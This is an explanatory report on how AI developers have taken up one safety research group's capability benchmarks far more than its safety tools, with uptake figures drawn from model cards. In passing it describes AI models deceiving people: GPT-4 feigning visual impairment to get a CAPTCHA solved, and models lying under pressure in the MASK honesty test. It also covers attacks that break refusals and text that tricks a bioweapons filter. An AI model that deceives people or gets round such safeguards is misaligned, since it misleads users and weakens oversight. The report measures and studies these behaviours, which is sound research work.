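# Why AI developers adopted safety researchers' capability benchmarks more than their safety tools

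## What did these researchers build, and what makes a tool a safety tool?

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, test each new model before release and publish many of the scores. Tests that appear repeatedly in these publications include MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, which measure what a model knows and which problems it can solve. All three come from a small group of researchers who describe their field as AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The group formed at the University of California, Berkeley, and since 2022 has been based at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its members have also written tests of honesty, moral conduct and weapons-related knowledge, and developed ways to train models not to produce harmful material.

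### The researchers

Dan Hendrycks connects all of this work. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he took his doctorate at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. His first paper, from an internship in 2016, was unrelated to safety. It introduced the GELU, a small mathematical function that many language models now apply throughout their networks. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said that he had wanted one paper of that kind to show he could do the work, and that he had concentrated on safety ever since. By that account, he was already concentrating on safety when he worked on MMLU and MATH, four and five years later.

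Steinhardt and Song co-authored MMLU, MATH, and ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements released a month before MMLU. In September 2021, Hendrycks and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. The Center for AI Safety describes the paper in *AI Safety Research* as a roadmap for the field. Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center in 2022. Its mission statement, in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists safety research, building up the field of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards.

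These researchers are only loosely a group. They have a core that includes Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored MMLU in 2020 and the honesty test MASK in 2025, but the author list of a single paper can span some twenty institutions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, co-produced both MASK and Humanity's Last Exam. Hendrycks advises Scale AI and the developer xAI, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. So the people who write these tests have some ties to the industry whose models they test.

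### Benchmarks, model cards and uptake

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as collections of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming or biology. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark in which a model picks one of four answers to each question. The model's score is the share it gets right, so blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. MMLU is a capability benchmark, which means that a higher score shows the model can do more, whatever it is used for.

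While building a model, developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of it. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 1,540 MMLU questions for this kind of tuning, separate from those used for the final score. At release, developers use scores to show customers and rivals how the model compares with others. Over time, a popular benchmark also becomes a target. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that benchmarks set goals for model development, and they open with the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that "benchmarks shape a field". If that is right, developers' choice of which tests to aim at matters a good deal.

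The scores usually appear in a model card or system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and assesses its safety. These documents can also include anecdotes. OpenAI's 2023 documentation for GPT-4 describes a trial in which the model pretended to have a visual impairment while trying to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode and notes that one suggestive case is not a reliable measure of how often a model deceives.

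Uptake means use by a developer, and it has three levels that require very different amounts of commitment. At the lowest level, a developer only has to report a result at release, for example by including its model's MMLU score in the model card.

At the next level, the result changes whether, when or to whom the company releases the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose one way to do this for hazardous knowledge. The company would remove such knowledge from a model, serve that version to the public, and keep the unrestricted one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. They do not report that any developer has done this. Li and colleagues note that the major developers have frameworks for measuring biological, chemical and cyber hazards but keep many of the details private, which makes this level the hardest for an outsider to observe.

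The deepest level is use in training, where the tool alters the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used their own safety method to retrain Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and called the result Cygnet. This example illustrates the level but is little evidence of demand, because the researchers were adopting a method they had invented. Capability benchmarks can enter training too. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions and designated 7,500 of them for training.

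### The nine items

The last two papers on the list are *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ETHICS, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test of whether models stick to their refusals. Hendrycks also helped create MACHIAVELLI, a test built on text adventure games. The table's description of it follows the *Safetywashing* paper.

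| Date | Item | Side | What it measures or does | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | MMLU | Capability | Knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| March 2021 | MATH | Capability | Solving problems from high-school mathematics competitions | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| January 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | Capability | Answering 2,500 expert-written academic questions in dozens of subjects | Phan and colleagues |
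| August 2020 | ETHICS | Safety | Predicting common moral judgements about everyday situations | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| April 2023 | MACHIAVELLI | Safety | Power-seeking, harmfulness and competence of AI agents in text adventure games | Ren and colleagues |
| February 2024 | HarmBench | Safety | Whether a model keeps refusing 510 harmful behaviours under attack | Mazeika and colleagues |
| March 2024 | WMDP | Safety | Knowledge close to what an attacker would need for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | Li and colleagues |
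| June 2024 | Circuit breakers | Safety | A training method that interrupts a model as it begins a harmful output | Zou and colleagues |
| March 2025 | MASK | Safety | Whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie | Ren and colleagues |

### Where the two-way split breaks down

The "Side" column groups the nine items by the purpose for which the researchers made them. Several would change sides if they were grouped by what they measure.

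WMDP is the clearest case of a capability test in which a high score is a warning. Like MMLU's, its questions have four options and one correct answer, and a model that answers more of them correctly knows more. WMDP is a dangerous-capability test because of what that knowledge could indicate. Li and colleagues chose questions that border on dangerous knowledge without giving it away, for example about techniques that are a precursor to engineering a new virus, or about components of a cyberweapon. They argue that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove the model unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

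They also meant WMDP as a score to lower. Their paper includes an "unlearning" method, which retrains a model to remove a body of knowledge. They count it as a success when accuracy falls on WMDP but holds on MMLU. The safety result therefore depends on a capability benchmark as its control, because without a measure of general knowledge, they could not tell whether a model had lost its knowledge of virology or had become worse at everything.

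ETHICS also tests knowledge, in this case of morality. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common sense, all of them clear-cut by design. For example, taking a penny from the pavement is usually acceptable, but taking cash from a wallet on the pavement is not. Paid workers, mostly English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, wrote many of the scenarios and relabelled them, and the researchers threw out those on which the workers disagreed. A high score shows that a model can predict the verdict such people would give, but not that it will act on that verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues are open about this, saying that the dataset serves to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge". ETHICS also overlaps with capability testing, because MMLU's section on moral scenarios includes some of the same questions, which count towards safety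 in ETHICS and general knowledge in MMLU.

MACHIAVELLI is a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do rather than what it knows or can do. An AI agent plays through a story in which it can lie, seize power or hurt other characters to reach its goals, and the test records what it does. MACHIAVELLI also measures capability to some extent, since it scores how competently the agent plays. HarmBench is similar but adds an adversary, and it counts how often an attack gets a model to do something it should refuse.

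MASK is the most careful attempt to separate a model's knowledge from its conduct. Ren and colleagues compare the truth about some fact, the model's belief $B$ about it, and the statement $S$ that the model makes under pressure. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. The testers ask the model for this figure several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement for someone who would prefer another number. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. The model is accurate if $B$ matches the truth, and it lies if $S$ differs from $B$. A model can therefore be honest or dishonest regardless of how much it knows.

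A test of factual accuracy would have ranked the 27 models that Ren and colleagues studied very differently from a test of lying. They found that the rank correlation with the computing power used to train a model was 87 per cent for accuracy and minus 60 per cent for honesty. This doesn't show that scale makes models lie, because the sample mixes companies with different training recipes, and Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to design choices and fine-tuning. The honesty score also doesn't penalise a model for dodging the question.

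The MASK paper goes further and asserts that safety risks stem from propensities. That seems too strong. WMDP, which shares several authors with MASK, assumes instead that a model with no bad tendencies can be dangerous if it knows enough and someone who intends harm asks for its help.

Circuit breakers do not fit on the scale from knowledge to conduct, because they are not a test. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and attackers look for phrasings that get round the refusal. Zou and colleagues act instead on the representations, the patterns of internal activity that a model passes through on its way to an output. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

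$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_0(x_s),\, r(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where $r_0$ is the representation in the original model, $r$ the one in the model under training, $x_s$ a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. The first term falls to zero once the new representation of harmful text stands at right angles to the old one, so that the model loses the thread when it starts down that path. The second keeps its handling of ordinary text where it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests, over nine kinds of attack and one condition without any, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely moved (8.05 to 8.00). The harmful requests came from HarmBench. A safety method, like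 unlearning before it, had to borrow tests of both kinds to show that it worked.

The six items share a purpose, and "safety tool" is a convenient name for them. The term covers safety benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests and training methods intended to make models safer. A safety benchmark is one that its makers present as measuring a safety property such as honesty, lack of bias or refusal of harmful requests. A benchmark presented this way can still measure mostly general ability, so a gain in capability can pass for a gain in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

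A small group of researchers, always including Hendrycks, made three capability benchmarks and six tools for making models safer or checking that they are safe. Developers have reported using the benchmarks far more than the safety tools, although the researchers made both with safety as their aim.

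## How did MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam become standard?

When the three benchmarks were released, the best language models did badly on them, which left plenty of room for scores to rise. MMLU and MATH are now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the tests no longer separate them. Humanity's Last Exam, which is less than two years old, is moving towards saturation.

### MMLU

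By 2020, researchers were running out of hard tests for language models. The top models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and they passed it on SuperGLUE, a harder replacement, in about the same time. Other tests covered common sense that almost every child has, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test subjects that people have to study.

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for real exams, including the Graduate Record Examination, which many American universities use to select postgraduates, and the US Medical Licensing Examination. One question is which damaged blood vessel explains a man's low blood calcium after a thyroid operation. Others cover marketing, formal logic or US foreign policy. The test itself has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. The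 rest serve as examples or are used for tuning.

Scoring a model on MMLU takes little effort. The model reads up to five solved examples, followed by the question, and assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. A program takes the most probable letter as the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because the field had no standard way to grade free text.

The best score on MMLU at launch was 48.9 per cent, from UnifiedQA, a model already trained on other sets of questions and answers. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, while the smaller versions did about as well as guessing. GPT-3 was also uneven across subjects, with 69 per cent on US foreign policy and 26 per cent on college chemistry. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8 per cent, using the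 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they could find it and "an educated guess" where they could not.

Model developers soon began using MMLU to compare their models with earlier ones. *UL2* (2022) introduced a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and included a table of MMLU scores. The new model scored 39.2 per cent without seeing any solved examples, against 27.5 per cent for a version of the older T5. GPT-3, which had almost nine times as many parameters, had scored about 37.7 per cent under the same condition in 2020. *Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024), the report on a model from the French company Mistral, cited the papers that introduced MMLU and MATH.

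By the time Humanity's Last Exam was published, the largest developers were reporting their own scores on older benchmarks. Phan and colleagues used these scores to compare the new exam with the older ones, taking them from OpenAI for GPT-4o and o1-preview, Google for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are not strictly comparable because the companies had not settled on one way to run the same test. On MMLU, Google gave its model five solved examples, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave theirs none and let them reason before answering.

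Phan and colleagues also report that the leading models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 2020 estimate for experts. At that level, a better model has few points left to gain, and some of those depend on faulty questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten answer choices, and MMMLU is a translation into other languages. Neither comes from Hendrycks's group, but both reuse its questions, so MMLU remains influential even though it is no longer as useful as a test itself.

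### MATH

The problems in MATH come from several decades of competitions for school students, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One example in their paper is to count the different pairs that can be chosen from a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven).

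Guessing is much harder on MATH than on MMLU, because the model has to produce the answer itself. A program takes the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one. It treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignores spaces, and accepts the factors of an expression in any order. It doesn't check the working, so a model gets full marks for a right answer even if its reasoning was bad, and no marks if a slip at the end of a good argument makes the answer wrong.

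When MATH was released, the best model scored 6.9 per cent. It was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained on a large set of extra mathematics exercises. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger but without that training, scored 5.2 per cent. Six university students also tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. The one who disliked mathematics got 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent. Such a small test gives only a rough idea of human ability, but the students clearly did better than the models.

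Accuracy on MATH rose so slowly with model size that Hendrycks and colleagues projected that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40 per cent. They called this impractical and concluded that progress on MATH would probably need new algorithms. The projection assumed that the trend would continue, which it did not. By 2025 developers had moved on to harder competition problems, particularly that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME was already one of MATH's sources, and Hendrycks and colleagues had placed its problems at level 5, the most difficult. A new AIME also appears every year, so a model whose training ended earlier cannot have seen its problems.

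So MATH fell out of use, though the kind of question it made popular survived. Even its successor is now dated. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, lists AIME 2025 among the "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, alongside MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues created Humanity's Last Exam as a much harder replacement for MMLU. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a Hebrew psalm verse end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the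 others require a short exact answer. Around 14 per cent include an image.

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Of the 22 people on the organising team, 13 worked on it as Scale AI staff, including two of the three senior authors.

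Humanity's Last Exam sent questions to human reviewers only if current models failed to answer them. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. All the models had to fail a question with an exact answer. One model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a smaller set of trusted reviewers made the final choice.

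The rules for Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions related to weapons of mass destruction and required reviewers to reject any question about what is ethical. The exam therefore avoids the subjects of WMDP and ETHICS, two of the group's own safety tools, whereas MMLU shares some questions with ETHICS.

The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, but the organisers have kept another set private, and they made a second private set from questions contributed after the launch. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

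A language model, o3-mini, marks the answers against the key. On the full exam, the best score in the paper's table of models from around launch was 8.0 per cent, from o1. GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not read images, so they took only the text questions, scoring 8.5 and 13.4 per cent respectively. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that scores were low partly by design, because they had removed the questions that existing models could answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two highest scorers, were not used for that filtering. A score near zero at launch is therefore weak evidence about how the next model will do.

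The exam also asks each model how confident it is in its answer, and measures how far that confidence is from the model's accuracy. At launch this calibration error was above 70 per cent for every model, because the models were usually wrong but confident. It is arguably the part of the exam closest to a safety measure, but few people use it. According to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users often reduce the exam to a single number, typically accuracy.

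### Wrong answers in the key

The rule that models must fail a question increases the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 submitted questions have this fault, and that models can solve 80 per cent of the other 95. The filter removes 76 of the sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps all five faulty ones, because a model that solves them correctly disagrees with the key and is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 5 of the remaining 24, or 21 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the real filter was about as strict, passing fewer than one attempt in five.

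After that stage only people could catch the faulty questions, and the organisers let reviewers skip the full check of a solution if it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, later checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. About 29 per cent had wrong or misleading answers, The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

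The organisers, Phan and colleagues, corrected errors but disputed how common they were. After the launch they opened a "bug bounty" for errors and hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full. In April 2025 they finalised the exam at 2,500 questions, having removed confirmed errors and any questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. Their audit of 200 questions gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argue that FutureHouse's method was close to this stricter count.

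Phan and colleagues give good reasons for using several reviewers. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Their other main defence is less convincing. They say that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot easily confirm from the literature. That may be true, but it also means that nobody else can easily tell whether the answer key is right. They have promised a version called HLE-Rolling that they will keep correcting and extending.

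Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, several leading models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. They accepted only 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and labeled 689 uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the resulting version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

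The figure of 1,832 is not a count of wrong answer keys. Over half of the types of fault that Zhai and colleagues looked for concern the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and they classed a question as uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle it. Some of them are also on the team that makes Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, so they had an interest in the results. But even by the organisers' own figure, experts dispute about 15 per cent of the keys. If the experts are right, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85 per cent, which matters when scores are high.

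### Scores with and without tools

Developers began using the exam within weeks. In February 2025, OpenAI's "deep research" agent scored 26.6 per cent, which Fortune (2025) described as nearly triple the roughly 9 per cent scored by o1 and DeepSeek-R1. However, deep research could search the web, while the other two had answered without help, so the comparison combined the gain from a better model with the gain from web access.

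This confusion has persisted. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes Scale AI's official leaderboard for covering only models without tools, and other lists for mixing results on the full exam with results on the text questions. The table below separates the two kinds of run. It draws on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects the scores developers report in model cards and launch announcements. Nobody has independently confirmed most of these scores.

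| Model | Developer | With tools (%) | Without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 70.0 | not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 62.1 | not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 56.0 | not listed |
| Gemini Deep Research Max | Google DeepMind | 54.6 | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 52.2 | not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 51.5 | 37.8 |

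Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on the list in late October 2026, at 70.0 per cent. Tools added 17 points to the score of one DeepSeek model and 14 to the other's. The 8.0 per cent that o1 scored at launch is therefore most comparable with 42.7 per cent, not 70.0. That is still a large rise in under two years. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025.

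A difference of two or three points between companies means little, because even two scores obtained with tools may not measure the same thing. Meta gave Muse Spark a browser but blocked several sites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, where people share datasets, presumably because a model could otherwise look up the exam's published answers. DeepSeek does not describe its tools in detail. Meta used o3-mini to mark the answers, as the organisers had, but another entry on the list was marked by Claude Opus 4.6.

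Artificial Analysis has already replaced the original 2,500-question Humanity's Last Exam in its rankings with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. It announced the change on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and now lists the original as a legacy evaluation, alongside MMLU-Pro and MATH-500.

### GPQA, a test made for research on supervision

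Safety researchers other than Hendrycks and his colleagues also produced work that became a standard capability test. For GPQA, David Rein and colleagues asked experts to write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a person could not answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, despite spending more than half an hour on average with full access to the web.

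GPQA was designed to have that gap between experts and non-experts so that it could support "realistic scalable oversight experiments", a phrase Ren and colleagues quote. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To study this, a researcher needs questions with known answers that the supervisor cannot work out alone. The researcher can then give the supervisor help from an AI model, which may be wrong or misleading, and measure whether the supervisor answers correctly more often.

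Developers instead give the questions straight to the model and publish the share it gets right, with no supervisor involved. They often use GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions that two experts each answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it when GPQA came out, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as a standard evaluation for leading models. A high score now counts as an achievement, but in the original research it would mainly have shown that supervision was becoming an urgent problem.

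GPQA Diamond also required two experts to reach each answer independently, which makes a wrong answer key much less likely. Humanity's Last Exam required that models fail each question, but not that a second expert solve it. GPQA Diamond has still become saturated, and Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy evaluation too.

### How close is reporting to universal?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, states that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, but its own table suggests that many results go unreported. The table covers nine capability benchmarks and seven well-known models, mostly from late 2025. Developers reported results for 36 of the 63 combinations, or 57 per cent.

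The filled cells are also unevenly spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 have eight each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have three each. Grok 4.1 has none, even though Hendrycks advises its developer, xAI. "Near-universal" fairly describes the three American developers at the top of the table, which filled 24 of their 27 cells, but not the other four models, which have 12 of 36 filled. Still, six of the seven models have at least some results, and Stanford HAI's matching table for safety and other "responsible AI" benchmarks is far emptier.

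The table gives limited information about the benchmarks from Hendrycks's group, because only two of its nine rows trace back to the group. One row covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU together, so a developer that has dropped the original test still gets a tick if it reports a successor. The other covers only Humanity's Last Exam, in the form the group gave it. MATH has no row, and the only row for school competition mathematics is for AIME 2025.

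In late 2026 some launch announcements featured these tests even less. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, named nine benchmarks from the graphs that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 in November. They mostly cover multi-step work by AI agents, such as coding, science or legal tasks. MMLU, MATH, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are not among them, although his list is incomplete and OpenAI may have reported them elsewhere. One of the nine is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score in which HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10 per cent, so Humanity's Last Exam still contributed indirectly to one of OpenAI's headline numbers.

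## How much do developers use the same researchers' safety tools?

A second table in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows which results developers had reported for the same seven models on nine benchmarks for safety and other aspects of "responsible AI". They had reported results for 5 of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark, or 8 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for capability benchmarks. Three of the five results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one is for Mistral 3 Large, and one is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only model with a score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 have no results. Stanford HAI also noted this gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

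The nine benchmarks cover subjects as varied as social bias (BBQ), factual accuracy (SimpleQA) and hacking (Cybench). Only HarmBench and WMDP come from Hendrycks's group. At most three of their 14 cells in the table contain a result, because GPT-5.2's only score is for StrongREJECT and Mistral's model has only one score in total. Stanford HAI did not track MASK, MACHIAVELLI or ETHICS.

### The blank column for Grok 4.1

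One of the four blank columns is wrong. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports scores for three of the nine benchmarks: WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. Adding these brings the total to 8 of 63, or 13 per cent, which is still less than a quarter of the rate for capability benchmarks.

The correction matters more for Hendrycks's group than for the overall count, because the card also covers two of the group's tools that Stanford HAI left out, MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Jasper Götting and colleagues, including Hendrycks and two researchers who had worked on WMDP, Nathaniel Li and Long Phan, published VCT in 2025. It consists of expert-level questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Like WMDP, it tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is closer to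 practical laboratory work.

Grok 4.1's card reverses the usual reporting pattern. It includes three of the group's safety tools, among them MASK, but none of the nine capability benchmarks in Stanford HAI's other table, which include Humanity's Last Exam. This may be partly because Hendrycks advises xAI. A mistake in one column is a reason to be cautious about the other blank columns, including those for Google's and Meta's models.

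### Tests of weapons-related knowledge

xAI has kept reporting WMDP and the VCT. Both have their own sections in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, and the human baselines that xAI took from earlier research.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Human experts |
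|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 87 | 87 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 61 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83 | 84 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 43 |
| WMDP, cyber | 79 | 84 | 83.2 | 90.1 | not given |
| VCT | 60 | 61 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 22 |

The first two columns cover only questions without images, so the rise on the VCT is approximate. Every model in the table scores far above the experts, though xAI warns that the human baselines probably understate how well specialists could do on questions in their own area.

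In 2025, xAI wrote that it had added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge in response to its evaluation results, which included scores on WMDP and the VCT. These filters screen users' requests before the model answers them. In xAI's own tests, the filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests about restricted biology, and 20 per cent when the request also included text meant to trick the filter. Adding the filters comes close to using the evaluation results in a deployment decision, because it changed what the public could get from Grok 4.1, although the results did not stop the model's release.

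By August 2026, xAI was treating the two tests as "safety-threshold evaluations" under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It reports that Grok 4.6 falls below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Grok 4.6 got 90 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, but the card doesn't give the thresholds as numbers.

WMDP has also become less useful for this purpose. As Li and colleagues had acknowledged, only a low score is informative, so the test is good for ruling out weak models as threats. A score of 90 per cent does not show whether a model is a threat.

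Anthropic uses the VCT in a decision with clearer consequences. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk: CB-1, for capabilities related to making known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. A note in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to the VCT evaluation for CB-1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having CB-1 capabilities, so it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. The VCT is only part of the evidence, but the decision affects what millions of ordinary users can ask about biology.

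To judge whether a model has reached CB-2, Anthropic relies partly on exercises in which teams of experts work with the model for hours. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi agreed, but complained that nobody knew what number would have changed that conclusion. xAI's thresholds have the same problem because they don't include numbers.

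OpenAI probably uses the VCT too, or something very similar. Its cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 Instant both list a test called "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" under Preparedness, the company's programme for assessing dangerous capabilities. The title fits the VCT, which combines images with questions about virology protocols. But the section heading doesn't contain the VCT's name, so anyone who counts uptake by searching for benchmark names will miss it.

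### MASK

MASK is the most widely adopted of the group's propensity tests, with both xAI and Anthropic reporting scores on it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model, 90.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives a rate of 91.7 per cent for Opus 4.7.

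xAI publishes the opposite figure, the rate at which a model lies. For Grok 4.1 this was 49 per cent when the model reasoned before answering and 46 per cent when it did not. The company says that training Grok 4.1 to be honest made it lie less. That may be true in comparison with the same model before the training, but Grok 4, its predecessor, had a lower rate of 43 per cent. xAI does not say whether it used MASK's own questions in training, so all that is clear is that it used MASK to measure the result.

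xAI also wrote MASK into its rules for managing risk. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's 2025 framework set a limit of 50 per cent on dishonesty. A week later, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 per cent. It argued in the model card that this was not a serious concern, because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. The post disputes that reasoning, since an AI agent that writes and runs code is hardly exempt from the risk that people lose control of it. It also considers a limit of 50 per cent absurdly lenient. Grok 4.1 later came in just under that figure.

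xAI set the limit aside within a week, so it did not restrain the company much. But critics could point this out only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. Few other safety benchmarks have been used to set a numerical release threshold that outsiders can check.

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI replaced MASK with its own version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. With this grading, the dishonesty rate was 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6. Both the models and the grading had changed since Grok 4.1, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall from 49 per cent came from more honest behaviour.

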